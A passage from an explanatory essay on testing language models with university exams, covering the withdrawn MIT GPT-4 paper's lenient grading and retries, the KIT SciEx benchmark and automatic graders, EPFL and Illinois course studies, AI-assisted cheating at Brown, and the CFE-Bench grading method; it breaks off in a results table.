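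One mistake worked against the model. In the zero-shot prompts of the 15-attempt procedure, the code swapped the question and the expert, so the prompts identified GPT-4 as the exam question and gave the expert's name as the question to answer. The prompts still contained the text of the question, so GPT-4 may have answered some correctly anyway.

The students also reran GPT-4 without examples or retries, then graded some of the answers themselves and left others to volunteers with PhD-level expertise. On the first 96 questions, about 58% of the answers were correct and 32% incorrect, and the students classed the rest as mostly correct or invalid. AIM's *The Rise of Lame LLM Papers* gives 62.5% for the rerun, which would be 60 of 96 and may include a few mostly correct answers. The students warned that they had not yet double-checked the grades. Still, the paper had reported 90%, and chance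 would move the result by only about ten points either way in a random sample of this size.

This gap of about 30 points is most likely due to a lenient automatic grader. The examples and retries cannot explain it, because the paper's 90% was for a single attempt without examples. However, the comparison does not isolate the grader's effect, since the students graded new answers rather than the ones in the paper.

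The paper's zero-shot results for 3,825 questions also suggest that the grading was lenient. GPT-4 got 91% on questions with open answers but only 81% on multiple choice, where guessing helps and the grader only has to compare letters. It also got 89% on the 147 questions whose official solution was an image, although it could answer only in text. The students argued that GPT-4 may overlook its own misconceptions when it grades, and that researchers should at least compare its grades with human ones on a random sample.

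### What retries do to a score

Suppose a model has a 1/3 chance of solving a question at each attempt, whatever happened before. This is about the share of the curriculum that the paper reports for GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor. The chance of eight failures in a row is (2/3)⁸, or about 4%. If a grader with the master solution stops at the first success, the model's expected score with up to eight attempts is

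1 − (2/3)⁸ ≈ 96%

The model is no better at the subject than it was on the first attempt. The same formula applies to guessing at random among four options, and to an unanswerable question when the grader accepts one wrong answer in ten (a hypothetical rate).

| Attempts allowed | Model solves 1/3 of the time | Model guesses among four options | Grader accepts 1 in 10 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
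| 1 | 33% | 25% | 10% |
| 2 | 56% | 44% | 19% |
| 4 | 80% | 68% | 34% |
| 8 | 96% | 90% | 57% |
| 15 | 99.8% | 99% | 79% |

Of 288 questions of the first kind, we would expect fewer than one to remain unsolved after 15 attempts. Multiple-choice questions made up 16% of the MIT test set, and even guessing almost always gets those right within 15 attempts. The last column may explain how GPT-4 got credit for questions with missing information. Each retry gives the grader another chance to accept a wrong answer, so a grader that is acceptable for one attempt per question can be far too lenient for 15.

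In practice, attempts at the same question are not independent, because a model that misreads a question will often misread it again. If the model always solves the same third of the questions and never the others, retries add nothing. The true effect of retries lies somewhere between this case and full independence, and we can't tell where from the paper's final score.

The retry prompts did not include the master solution unless one of the examples contained it. For the first three prompts, the program started a new conversation each time, so GPT-4 had no indication that an earlier answer was wrong, but the program kept asking after each failure. In the rounds of criticism, the prompt included GPT-4's previous answer, and one of the prompts began "Please provide feedback on the following incorrect answer." A student who rereads an answer during an exam isn't told whether it is wrong, and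 may well change a correct answer to a wrong one.

### Replies and withdrawal

Wccftech (2023) reports the paper's claim that people had double-checked GPT-4's answers by hand, and Chowdhuri's objection that the program had used the recorded correct answer to decide when to switch methods. The objection holds even if the manual check was thorough, because such a check can catch wrong answers that the automatic grader accepted but cannot undo the retries. The manual check also evidently failed to remove the questions that had no answer. AIM mentions another defence, that the paper had not yet been through peer review, and rejects it because any of the 15 authors could have noticed the problems.

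Three of those authors, the MIT professors Armando Solar-Lezama, Tonio Buonassisi and Yoon Kim, said in a statement published on 24 June that Drori had posted the paper without the consent of many co-authors, even though others had told him to correct problems first. According to iSchools' *News Feature* (2023), which summarises an article in the *Chronicle of Higher Education*, Solar-Lezama also said that MIT's instructors had not permitted the use of their course materials, despite Drori's assurance that they had. The three students also held the supervising authors responsible, because several of the other authors were undergraduates.

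Drori withdrew the paper the same day. The only reason he gave in his note was that he and his coauthors had not received permission to release the data or the model they had trained on it. He did not mention the errors, and the abstract remains online with its claim of a perfect score.

The professors' statement ends, "And no, GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree," which goes further than the students' critique. According to 新智元, the students claimed only that the paper had failed to show that language models could pass MIT's courses, not that the models couldn't pass them. The students' own figure of about 58% covers questions pooled from many courses, so it doesn't show whether a model would pass or fail any one of them. Written work is much less of an obstacle for later models. The Next Web's *MIT report says AI can complete almost any undergraduate assignment it sets* reports that an MIT committee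 found in 2026 that AI can credibly answer almost any written undergraduate assignment.

### Who may see the master solution, and when

This case shows why only the grader should see the master solution, and only after the model's answer is final. Until then, nothing that depends on the solution should influence the answer, including a grader's verdict on an earlier attempt. Aaronson followed this rule when he kept the mark GPT-4 received for its first description of a circuit, although a different instruction had produced a better description.

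The rule still allows worked examples if they come from other material, such as homework from earlier years, and if the researchers first remove duplicates and other parts of the same problem. It also allows several attempts if the choice between them does not depend on the solution. For instance, the program can submit the answer that the model gives most often. Researchers can also report the share of questions that a model solves at least once in a fixed number of attempts, but that share is not comparable to a student's exam score, and readers need to know the number of attempts.

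People can break the rule without putting a solution into any prompt. A former Google Brain researcher who posts as hardmaru, quoted by 新智元, criticised the growing habit of trying prompts on a known test and keeping those that score best. The solutions then indirectly influence the model's answers through the choice of prompt. To avoid this, researchers can choose the prompt using separate practice questions and run the test only once.

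## Karlsruhe: lecturers grade models on computer science exams

The three MIT students wanted researchers to check GPT-4's grading against at least a sample of human grades. In *SciEx*, Dinh, Mullov and colleagues (2024) gave seven language models real computer science exams from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), without showing them the master solutions. Lecturers graded all 1,120 answers, and three automatic graders then marked the same answers, so the automatic grades could be checked against a full set of human ones.

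### Ten exams and seven models

The ten exams date from 2022 to 2024 and come from nine courses, including databases, algorithms and theoretical computer science. Lecturers supplied the exams and agreed to their publication, so the exams are not a representative sample of the degree. Four of the nine courses are about AI. The exams contain 154 different questions, 33 of them with images. Lecturers rated each question as easy, medium or hard. For most questions they also supplied a master solution and the students' average score, but 37 have no student average.

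The models answered one question at a time, in the language of the exam. When a question asked for a drawing, they described it in words. Four of the seven models could not process images and received only the text of image questions, so their totals partly reflect the missing images. The researchers also ran Qwen, one of the larger open models, in a version compressed to 2 bits per parameter, which usually makes a model less accurate.

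### One lecturer per answer

The lecturers, most of whom had designed the questions, graded the models' answers as they would grade students'. They did not see the models' names, but they knew they were grading models. Students usually write by hand, and the models' answers were longer than students' and often repeated the question. Dinh and colleagues concede that knowing the answers came from models could have biased the marks.

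Blind grading is possible but takes more work. For *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) copied ChatGPT's answers to an algorithms and data structures exam onto an exam sheet by hand. Graders at the University of Tübingen marked the sheet along with those of 200 students, without knowing which was ChatGPT's. ChatGPT narrowly passed, with 20.5 out of 40 points. Using the same method in Karlsruhe would have meant copying more than a thousand answers by hand.

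Each answer in SciEx has only one expert mark, so agreement between lecturers can't be measured. An invented question illustrates how much two lecturers' marks could differ. It is based on a pattern the KIT lecturers noticed, in which a model says a statement is true and then argues that it is false.

The question, worth four points, is whether every subset of a regular language is regular, and the answer must include a reason. A language here is a set of strings, and it is regular if a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise it. According to the master solution, the answer is no. The set of all strings of a's and b's is regular, but its subset of strings with some number of a's followed by equally many b's is not, because the machine would have to count without limit.

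Suppose a model answers "true" and then gives exactly this example and this reason.

| Step | Points | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict, "false" | 1 | 0 |
| A regular language with a subset that is not regular | 2 | 2 |
| Reason why the subset is not regular | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 3 |

A lecturer who follows the rubric line by line gives three points. Another might conclude that the answer shows no understanding of what its own example proves, and give one point or none. If an automatic grader gives three points and the lecturer gave one, the comparison counts the two-point difference as the automatic grader's error.

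### Scores against the students'

The models tested date from 2023 and early 2024, and those of late 2026 are far stronger, so the scores are out of date. The exams are also a poor test for newer models, because Dinh and colleagues published the questions with most of the master solutions.

| | Average exam score | Average German grade | Score on English questions without images |
|---|---|---|---|
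| Claude 3 Opus | 59.4% | 2.4 | 69.2% |
| GPT-4V | 58.2% | 2.5 | 70.8% |
| Students | 45.3% | 3.1 | 56.5% |
| Mixtral | 41.1% | 3.5 | 61.2% |
| Qwen | 35.4% | 3.7 | 56.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.8% | 3.9 | 47.8% |
| Mistral | 25.9% | 4.2 | 48.0% |
| Llava | 21.5% | 4.3 | 42.4% |

German grades run from 1.0, the best, to 5.0, and 4.0 is the worst passing grade. So five of the seven models had a passing average, including GPT-3.5, which earned only a third of the points. It could pass with so few because the lecturers adjusted the grade boundaries to the students' results. The average KIT student would have failed under the 50% pass mark that is common in Vienna.

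The two strongest models, Claude and GPT-4V (the version of GPT-4 that accepts images), beat the student average by 14 and 13 points respectively. Every model scored higher on English questions without images, but these questions were easier for the students too, who scored 11 points higher. Claude and GPT-4V kept about the same lead, while Mixtral went from 4 points behind the students to 5 points ahead.

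The models did better against the students in English than in German, and Dinh and colleagues conclude that the models are better in English. That may be true, but only two of the ten exams exist in both languages, so the comparison is largely between different courses. How the models compare with the students also depends on how the scores are averaged. If every question counts equally, all models except GPT-3.5 beat the students in English. In exam totals, where questions with more points count for more, Mistral and Llava also score below the students, even without the image questions.

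Claude and GPT-4V also outscored the students on image questions, though by a smaller margin than on text questions. Llava, the third model that could process images, scored far below them.

Students did best on the questions that lecturers had rated easy, whereas Claude and GPT-4V did better on the hard ones. The correlation between a model's scores and the students' scores on each question was only 0.4 to 0.6. Dinh and colleagues suggest that some easy questions return every year, so students learn the procedure by heart. Another possible reason is that many easy questions require calculation, while some hard ones require long texts. The lecturers' comments fit this explanation, as models miscounted the words in a text and had trouble comparing numbers, but easily reproduced standard lecture content. In the theory exam, which consists mostly of proofs, only Claude and GPT-4V passed, and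 their proofs sometimes went wrong at the same points as students' proofs.

The lecturers also noticed that some answers were well written but poor in content, which they rarely see in students. The models had no time limit and wrote at length, sometimes even when the question asked for a brief answer. A long answer is more likely to contain something that earns a point, so the comparison with students probably favors the models somewhat. But the students had prepared for these particular courses. In human–computer interaction, for example, many questions required context from the lectures that the models lacked.

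### What the automatic graders saw

GPT-4V, Mixtral and Llama 3 served as automatic graders. Each received the question, the answer and the maximum score, and had to give its reasons before the mark. The researchers tried this with and without the master solution, but never supplied a rubric, so the graders had to determine how to divide the points. They also tried adding, as examples, one or two answers that lecturers had already graded, taken from the same question, another question in the same exam, or a different exam.

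This gives 14 settings for each grader. The table shows the correlation with the lecturers' marks, first without examples and then for the best of the 14 settings. The figures for single questions cover only questions without images.

| Grader | Level | No master solution | With master solution | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | Single questions | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Mixtral | Whole exams | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
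| Llama 3 | Single questions | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3 | Whole exams | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4V | Single questions | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4V | Whole exams | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The paper's abstract gives only the highest of these figures, 0.948. Dinh and colleagues identified the best setting by comparing all 14 with the lecturers' marks, so its correlation would probably be slightly lower on a new set of exams. The choice of setting matters little for GPT-4V, whose correlation for whole exams never fell below 0.886.

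The master solution helped all three graders on these questions. Without it or any graded examples, Mixtral gave full marks to about two thirds of the answers, and the lecturers agreed in fewer than one in five of those cases. Graded examples helped less reliably. When given one example from the same question and no master solution, Mixtral and GPT-4V repeated the example's mark a quarter of the time.

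As a grader, GPT-4V was least reliable on the strongest model, Claude. Its grades had a correlation of 0.81 with the lecturers' grades for Llava's answers, but only 0.48 for Claude's. Without the master solution, it always ranked itself above Claude. Dinh and colleagues recommend automatic grading for new models, but many of these will be stronger than the grader.

### Why errors cancel in a total

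An automatic grader might give one answer two points more than the lecturer does and the next answer two points fewer. Both of its marks are wrong, but the total is right. Whether errors cancel out like this over a whole exam depends on what kind of errors the grader makes.

In a simple model, the lecturer's mark reflects the general strength of the language model, with a variance of 1, and how well it happens to do on that question, with a variance of 3. The automatic grader's mark is the lecturer's plus an independent error with a variance of 4. The correlation between the two marks for a single question is then

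r = √[(1 + 3) / (1 + 3 + 4)] ≈ 0.71

The exams in SciEx have about 16 questions on average. When we average the marks over 16 questions, the variance of general strength stays the same, but the other two variances shrink to a sixteenth:

r = √[(1 + 3/16) / (1 + 3/16 + 4/16)] ≈ 0.91

These values are close to GPT-4V's, although the grader has not become any better at judging an answer.

The result changes if the grader repeats part of its error throughout an exam, for instance by overrating everything that one model writes because the style is fluent. Suppose this part has a variance of 1 and the independent part a variance of 3. The correlation for single questions is still 0.71, but the repeated part does not shrink:

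r = √[(1 + 3/16) / (1 + 3/16 + 3/16 + 1)] ≈ 0.71

Constant generosity leaves both correlations unchanged, but one extra point per answer adds 16 points to every exam.

The only 70 exam totals come from models that averaged between 21.5% and 59.4%, so much of the high correlation comes from telling strong models from weak ones. The average marks GPT-4V gave put the seven models in almost the same order as the lecturers' did, swapping only Mixtral and Qwen. But it gave Qwen 6.6 percentage points more than the lecturers did, a larger difference than the 1.2 points between the lecturers' averages for Claude and GPT-4V.

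Grading errors that cancel out are acceptable for a rough ranking of models, but not for telling a student what was wrong with an answer or for comparing models by type of question.

### Newer graders, same answers

In a later bachelor's thesis at KIT, *Competitive LLM Assessment*, Sandan (2025) warns that the figure of 0.948 can mislead readers into thinking that the automatic grader marks individual answers much as experts do. Sandan repeated the test on the old answers with three newer Llama models as graders. Without a master solution, the largest, Llama 3.1 70B, reached a correlation of 0.62 for single questions, up from 0.45 for Llama 3 and about the same as GPT-4V. But for whole exams it reached only 0.67, compared with GPT-4V's 0.91. Its errors probably cancelled out less because it repeated more of them within an exam.

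It was also far too generous.

| Difficulty | Lecturers' average points | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 70B, knockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.33 | 2.65 | 1.96 |
| Medium | 1.80 | 3.72 | 2.91 |
| Hard | 2.32 | 5.99 | 4.65 |

The last column shows the remedy proposed in the thesis, which *Knockout LLM Assessment* (Sandan, Dinh and Niehues, 2025) also describes. The grader marks two answers to the same question side by side, and the better one advances to the next round, as in a knockout tournament. Each answer's final mark is the average of all the marks it received. The grader marks each pair twice, once in each order, to keep the order from affecting the result.

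With this method, the correlation rose from 0.62 to 0.65 for single questions and from 0.67 to 0.70 for whole exams. The marks came closer to the lecturers' but were still much too high, and on hard questions they were twice the lecturers' marks. The method also makes an answer's mark depend on which other answers it is compared with, whereas the lecturers' points are meant to follow a fixed standard.

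Master solutions had helped the original graders, but they lowered Llama 3.1 70B's correlation from 0.62 to 0.45 when it marked answers one at a time. They helped the 3B model and hurt the 1B model. Sandan does not explain the difference. Whether a master solution helps apparently depends on the grader and the prompt.

For the language models used as graders in 2026, scoring single answers is still harder than matching human graders' total scores. In the study by Habibullah and colleagues, the best model's totals were closer to the average of two human graders' totals than the two humans' totals were to each other. But in *Criterion-Referenceability Determines LLM-As-A-Judge Validity Across Physics Assessment Formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues report average errors of about 22% of the available points when models graded 771 university physics questions without a master solution.

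## Whole courses and degrees: Lausanne, Illinois and MIT

A degree takes dozens of courses, and a course grade often includes homework and projects as well as exams. In *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?*, Borges, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 questions from 50 EPFL courses to estimate how much of this work a chatbot could do. They wanted to measure how exposed the university's assessments are to students who use AI, which they call *vulnerability*, rather than how well a model reasons. This aim affected how they ran the test and counted the answers.

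### Eight attempts at every question

The 5,579 questions, in English and French, come from past exams, assignments and exercise sessions. About 62% are multiple choice, and the rest require a written answer. Each model answered the questions using eight prompting strategies, all simple enough for a student to copy.

Three of the strategies prompt the model to answer directly. One gives no example, another gives one worked example, and the third has the model play three experts in turn. Another three prompt the model to reason before answering. Two of these use chain of thought, one with examples and one without, and the other has the model simulate a discussion among experts. In the remaining two, the model reviews its own work before settling on an answer.

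In the strategy with one worked example, the example is the most similar question in the dataset, as in the withdrawn 2023 MIT paper. Borges and colleagues removed duplicates first, but the search could still pair two parts of the same problem.

| How the score is calculated | GPT-4's average |
|---|---|
| One attempt, direct question | 55.9% |
| One attempt, reasoning first | 65.1% |
| Most frequent result of the eight strategies | 65.8% |
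| Best result of the eight strategies | 85.1% |

The paper describes the last two figures as shares of questions answered correctly, but both include partial credit for written answers.

For multiple-choice questions, a student who knows nothing about the subject could reproduce the third row by asking eight times and submitting the most common choice. For written answers, the "most frequent result" is the most frequent grade, which a student would not see. In the paper's example, two of the eight answers are correct, two are mostly correct and four are mostly incorrect. The most frequent grade is therefore "mostly incorrect", worth 0.33 points, while the average is 0.58 and the best is 1.

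A student would score 85.1% by recognising the best answer every time it appeared. Borges and colleagues consider this realistic for someone with some knowledge of the subject, but few students could do it reliably. Retries alone also raise such a figure, as they did in the withdrawn MIT paper. Students hand in only one answer in an exam, so the figures of about 65% are much closer to their situation.

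### From graded answers to passed courses

The two models wrote 33,904 answers to the open questions, far too many for people to grade, so GPT-4 graded them using the question and the master solution but no rubric. It rated each answer as correct (1 point), mostly correct (0.66), mostly incorrect (0.33) or incorrect (0). As a check, 28 members of the teaching staff from 11 courses marked 3,732 of the answers on the same scale, without knowing which model or strategy had produced them. This took over 300 hours, at about five minutes per answer.

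GPT-4 and the staff gave the same grade, on average, 34% to 45% of the time, depending on the model and strategy. GPT-4 rarely gave the lowest grade. When the staff marked an answer "incorrect", GPT-4 marked it "mostly incorrect", worth a third of a point, 74% of the time. But GPT-4 also gave full marks less often than the staff did, so the average grades differed by only 2.75 percentage points.

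As in Karlsruhe, errors that cancel out over many answers can still be large in a smaller group, and whether a model passes a course depends on its average in that course alone. The table shows some of the grades for GPT-4's answers under one of the self-reviewing strategies.

| Course | Teaching staff | GPT-4 as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics of Data | 94.5% | 68.9% |
| Software Engineering | 66.1% | 84.1% |
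| Advanced Computer Architecture | 60.3% | 73.1% |
| Analysis I | 48.6% | 47.1% |
| Average of all 11 courses | 68.3% | 67.7% |

With a pass mark of 70%, GPT-4 would pass six of the 11 courses under the staff's grading and five under the automatic grader's, but only three courses are passes under both. The number of courses passed is therefore more reliable than a claim that the model passed a particular course.

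To assess degrees as well as single courses, Borges and colleagues grouped the courses by programme and counted those in which GPT-4's majority score reached 50%, 60% or 70%. Here are five of the nine programmes, with the paper's percentages converted into numbers of courses.

| Programme | Required courses covered | Courses tested | Passed at 50% | Passed at 60% | Passed at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
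| Engineering, first year | 5 of 12 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Chemistry, first year | 6 of 9 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Physics, bachelor's | 8 of 26 | 9 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Computer science, bachelor's | 10 of 21 | 12 | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| Data science, master's | 3 of 9 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 3 |

The results depend heavily on the pass mark. In physics, GPT-4 passes all nine courses at 50% but only three at 70%. The question in the paper's title is also much broader than the data, which for engineering cover five first-year courses.

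Even within a course, the score is not the grade a student would get. Borges and colleagues left out labs and projects and excluded about 57% of the material they had collected, including every question that needed an image. They did not weight exams and assignments as the courses do. They also did not deduct points for wrong multiple-choice answers, although some EPFL courses do. If a course deducts a third of a point for each wrong answer, a model that gets half the questions right scores 33% instead of 50%.

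### Why exposure is easier to measure than reasoning

Some of these choices matter less for measuring vulnerability than for testing reasoning. Contamination, for example, weakens the study as evidence of reasoning. But if an instructor reuses a past exam question, a student who copies an answer that GPT-4 recalled still gets the points. Courses are therefore just as vulnerable, at least while instructors keep setting similar questions.

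The study may understate how exposed courses are, because its strategies had to work for thousands of questions, whereas a student with one assignment can ask follow-up questions, point out mistakes and try again.

The results still give some evidence of which questions were difficult for GPT-4. In bachelor's courses, it scored 38 points lower on questions instructors rated very hard than on those they rated very easy. In Karlsruhe, by contrast, the two strongest models did better on hard questions than on easy ones. The subject matter may explain part of the difference, since GPT-4 was weak at long mathematical derivations and strong at writing code and text. The EPFL staff also noticed long answers that contained relevant material but did not solve the problem, and compared them to those of students who write down everything they know about a keyword in the hope of a few points.

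### A semester of control engineering in Illinois

*The Lazy Student's Dream* (Puthumanaillam, Bretl and Ornik, 2025) uses all the graded work from a single course as its test. The course, AE 353 at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, teaches third-year aerospace students to design control systems. In autumn 2024 it had about 115 graded tasks, made up of homework questions, two midterms, a final and three programming projects.

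The researchers imitated a student who wants to do as little work as possible. They pasted each task into the free version of ChatGPT, which ran GPT-4, and submitted the answer uncorrected. They supplied the questions as screenshots, as text with simplified formulas, or together with the relevant lecture notes. They also compared single attempts with several rounds. The homework platform immediately reports whether an answer is right, and they used this feedback for the next attempt. In the exams they asked ChatGPT to check its mathematics, and in the projects they had it write one section at a time.

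ChatGPT did best with lecture notes and several rounds of prompting, and the overall grade comes from this method. It takes more effort than the paper's title suggests, and the gain was small. On the midterms, ChatGPT scored 89.8% this way and 85.3% with a single screenshot.

| Type of work | ChatGPT | Class average |
|---|---|---|
| Homework | 90.38% | 91.44% |
| Exams | 89.72% | 84.81% |
| Projects | 64.34% | 80.99% |
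| Whole course | 82.24% | 84.99% |

Both totals are a B. The averages fit a course grade weighted 20% homework, 50% exams and 30% projects. Without the projects, and with the other weights kept in proportion, ChatGPT would have scored 89.9% and the class 86.7%. ChatGPT fell behind the students only because of the projects, a kind of work that Borges and colleagues had to leave out.

ChatGPT's project code usually did the basic job but handled errors badly and often failed when its parts had to work together. Its reports described methods well but gave weak reasons for design decisions. They also included advanced concepts from outside the course and numbers with more decimal places than were justified.

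The exams were more predictable. One part of the final reused homework questions with new values, and ChatGPT scored 97.4% on it. The written part consisted mostly of slightly modified midterm problems, on which it scored 86.5%. When the researchers gave ChatGPT the midterm solutions, which students had also received before the final, its score hardly changed. ChatGPT may have been trained on many such standard problems from textbooks, so its high score is weak evidence of how well it would solve unfamiliar ones.

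### The MIT committee's finding

The models in both studies are far weaker than those of 2026. In August 2026, the *Report of MIT's Ad Hoc Committee on AI Use*, written by professors, students and staff, concluded that AI can already produce "credible solutions" to almost any written undergraduate assignment, including essays, mathematics and science problems, proofs and coding.

This finding rests on the judgement of people who teach and take these courses, not on a graded test. The committee met weekly for a semester, held listening sessions, studied the policies of other universities and ran surveys. Its own survey, which asked how people use AI and what they think of it, had 1,632 responses, a response rate of 12%. The finding is plausible, since GPT-4 already earned about two thirds of the points in Lausanne and models have improved greatly since then. But an answer that looks credible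 can still lose many points when someone marks it against a rubric.

This hardly matters for the committee's purpose, because an instructor who can't tell whether a student or a chatbot wrote a passable answer can no longer judge the student by it. The committee recommends oral exams, portfolios and class conversations about work done at home, and it prefers supervised in-person exams to software that locks down a student's computer. It also warns that moving all assessment into the exam room would give students less reason to work on long, difficult problems.

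### Two exams at Brown

Researchers who compare a model with students also need to know that the students did their own work. Roberto Serrano, an economist at Brown University, had reason to doubt this in spring 2026. After a shooting on campus in December, he let his welfare economics class take the midterm at home. The exam was closed-book and designed to take two hours, and students could complete it at any time within an eleven-hour window.

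The 86 students averaged 96 out of 100, and about 40 had perfect scores. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’* that earlier classes had averaged between 65 and 80 on easier midterms. Serrano's graders put the questions into ChatGPT and got a convoluted argument for a result that has a short, direct proof. The same argument appeared in dozens of the students' papers.

Serrano then announced that the final would be in person. Twenty-seven students dropped the course or missed the exam, and the remaining 59 averaged about 48. He concluded that at least 50 students had used AI on the midterm. Others suggested that the final was harder, that students were more anxious in the exam room, or that scores near the maximum could only fall.

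*What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026) tested these explanations on the published scores of the 59 students. The correlation between the two exams was 0.06, and one student gained 4 points while others lost up to 100. If the final had been harder by the same amount for everyone, each student would have lost about 47 points and the correlation would have stayed high.

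Topaz and Bahl tested whether the correlation of 0.06 differed from chance by shuffling the final scores among the students many times and comparing the real pairing with the random ones. They found no detectable link between the two exams. Their models of a class that had worked without AI gave correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.7, even with generous allowances for format, anxiety and difficulty. Two comparisons of supervised and unsupervised tests, made before modern chatbots, found correlations of about 0.58 and 0.59.

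The scores alone do not prove that students cheated because, as Topaz and Bahl point out, a final that tested very different knowledge could also have broken the link. The shared proof makes it likely that many students used ChatGPT, but neither the proof nor the scores show how many.

### What is left of the student baseline

A language model that scored 80 on both Brown exams would have been 16 points below the students on the midterm and about 32 points above them on the final. Researchers could therefore have reported the same model as worse than students or far better, depending on which exam they chose.

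The midterm average is a poor baseline because it probably includes answers from a model. If so, the comparison is partly between chatbots, and the students' own contribution is unknown. The class average of 91.44% on the Illinois homework may have the same problem, since it dates from autumn 2024, when students could easily use ChatGPT.

The in-person average has a different weakness, because it excludes nearly a third of the class. About 22 of the 27 students who left had perfect midterm scores, and nobody knows how they would have done under supervision. Aaronson's class average similarly excluded struggling students who had dropped his course before the final.

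Grades have also risen well beyond this class. Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, analysed over 500,000 grades from 319 courses at a large Texas university between 2018 and 2025. He compared courses that had many writing and coding tasks with courses that had few. After ChatGPT's release, the share of A's rose by 13 percentage points in the courses with many such tasks. The rise was larger where homework counted for more of the grade. If students had simply learned more, their in-class exam results should have improved too.

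Response times changed in a similar way. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that unsupervised students taking mathematics assessments became about 11.6% faster on word problems that a chatbot can easily solve, relative to graph problems that it can't. It found no such change among supervised students.

Supervision stops students from using AI during an exam, but not while they prepare for it. *Argus* (2026), an analysis of AI use in homework, found that students whose homework showed few signs of AI use averaged 73.6% on exams, while those whose homework showed the most averaged 42.5%. Weaker students may use AI more often, so the gap does not measure lost learning. But an instructor at Brown also told The Brown Daily Herald that scores on her exams had fallen in the past year, although the content was roughly the same (*After AI cheating concerns, economics professors see in-person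 exams as a path forward*, 2026). If students now learn less from their homework, a model's score can rise relative to theirs even if the model has not improved.

Researchers can partly check whether homework still shows what students understand by comparing students' homework scores with their scores on supervised exams. *Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics* (2025) treats a sharp fall in the correlation between the two as a sign that it no longer does. Student scores from before ChatGPT avoid this problem, but older questions have had more time to enter the models' training data. Aaronson's 2019 final avoided both problems because it predated ChatGPT and was apparently unpublished when he gave it to GPT-4.

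New supervised exams will be easier to find. Topaz and Bahl report that scheduled take-home finals at Princeton fell from 168 in spring 2025 to 49 a year later, and the faculty has voted to put supervisors in every exam room. Long projects are harder to move into an exam room, so a trustworthy student average will be hardest to obtain for them. In Illinois, they were the only work on which students clearly outperformed the model.

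## Classroom Final Exam: checking only the final results

In Lausanne, GPT-4 and the teaching staff gave the same grade to fewer than half of the written answers. Both had to judge how good an imperfect answer was. Checking only the final result is easier. *Classroom Final Exam* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CFE-Bench, a benchmark graded this way, with 449 problems from university homework and exams. When the benchmark was released in February 2026, the best model solved 59.7% of them.

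### From course pages to 449 problems

The problems come from exams, quizzes and homework on public course web pages. Gao and colleagues preferred material that instructors had used repeatedly, because years of teaching and grading tend to expose unclear questions and wrong solutions. They thank six instructors for verifying their material and authorising its use. The withdrawn MIT paper had no such permission.

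Seventeen experts with at least a master's degree then spent 945 hours screening and revising the collection, or about two hours for each problem they kept. They removed problems they found too simple. The selection rules also exclude yes/no and multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions, and anything that requires a physical experiment. Most of the remaining problems are calculations. Of the 305 problems without images, 113 are in physics and 98 in mathematics. The other 144 problems need an image, such as a circuit diagram, and most are in physics or engineering.

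This makes CFE-Bench narrower than the courses it draws on, and probably harder. It lacks the easy questions that help students pass and the questions that ask for explanations of lecture content, which models answered well in Karlsruhe. Gao and colleagues also removed image problems if a model could solve them, or answer all their intermediate steps, without the image. This ensures that the image matters, but it also excludes problems because a model can do them, which an ordinary exam does not do. No class has sat these 449 problems as one exam, and the paper gives no student scores, so nobody can convert 59.7% into a grade.

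### Turning a master solution into variables

For each problem, experts listed the results that a correct answer must contain. Each result is a *variable* with a name, a description, a type (number, formula or other) and a correct value.

In one of the paper's examples, a heavy block of mass M slides at speed v₀ towards a much lighter puck of mass m, which rests at a distance L from a wall. The puck then bounces back and forth between the wall and the block, without any loss of energy, and gradually slows the block down. The task is to find how close the block gets to the wall "by explicitly analyzing each collision". The problem has a single variable:

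| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | x |
| Description | Minimum distance between block and wall, as a formula |
| Type | Formula |
| Correct value | L√(m/M) |

*Block and bouncing ball* (2003), a solution sheet from Harvard's physics department, derives the same result. Suppose a collision happens at a distance ℓ from the wall and leaves the puck with speed v and the block with speed V. Before they meet again, the two together travel 2ℓ, which takes a time of 2ℓ/(v + V). The next collision therefore happens at the distance

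ℓ′ = ℓ − V × 2ℓ/(v + V) = ℓ(v − V)/(v + V)

When no energy is lost, the two objects separate as fast as they approached each other, so the new speeds satisfy v′ − V′ = v + V. Multiplying the two equations gives

ℓ′(v′ − V′) = ℓ(v − V)

This product therefore stays the same from one collision to the next. After the first collision, the block still moves at almost v₀ and the puck at almost 2v₀, so the product is Lv₀. At the closest point, the block has stopped and the puck has all the energy, so the puck's speed is v₀√(M/m). Then xv₀√(M/m) = Lv₀, so x = L√(m/M). A block 100 times as heavy as the puck gets to within a tenth of L.

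The automatic grader, a model the paper calls GPT-mini, works in two steps. It first reads the answer and extracts a value for each variable, or writes "null" if it finds none. It does not see the correct values at this stage, so it can't search the answer for them. It then compares each extracted value with the correct one, without seeing the rest of the answer. It must accept equivalent forms, such as 0.5 for 1/2. An answer counts as correct only if every variable is correct.

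Even this comparison can require judgement. Assuming that the block and the puck have equal and opposite momentum at the closest point gives L√(m/(M + m)). In the problem, the puck is much lighter than the block, and for a block 100 times as heavy, this formula gives 0.0995L instead of 0.1L. But the grader has to check whether the two formulas simplify to the same expression, and they do not. Units can also cause problems. The extraction instructions require removing units from numbers, while the comparison instructions list 100 cm and 1 m as a match. Without the units, the grader might compare 100 with 1.

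### The test against expert labels

To test the method, experts labelled the answers that Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave to the 305 text problems as correct or incorrect. GPT-mini then graded the same answers in three ways. The last two columns show averages over repeated runs.

| What GPT-mini compared | Agreement with experts | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
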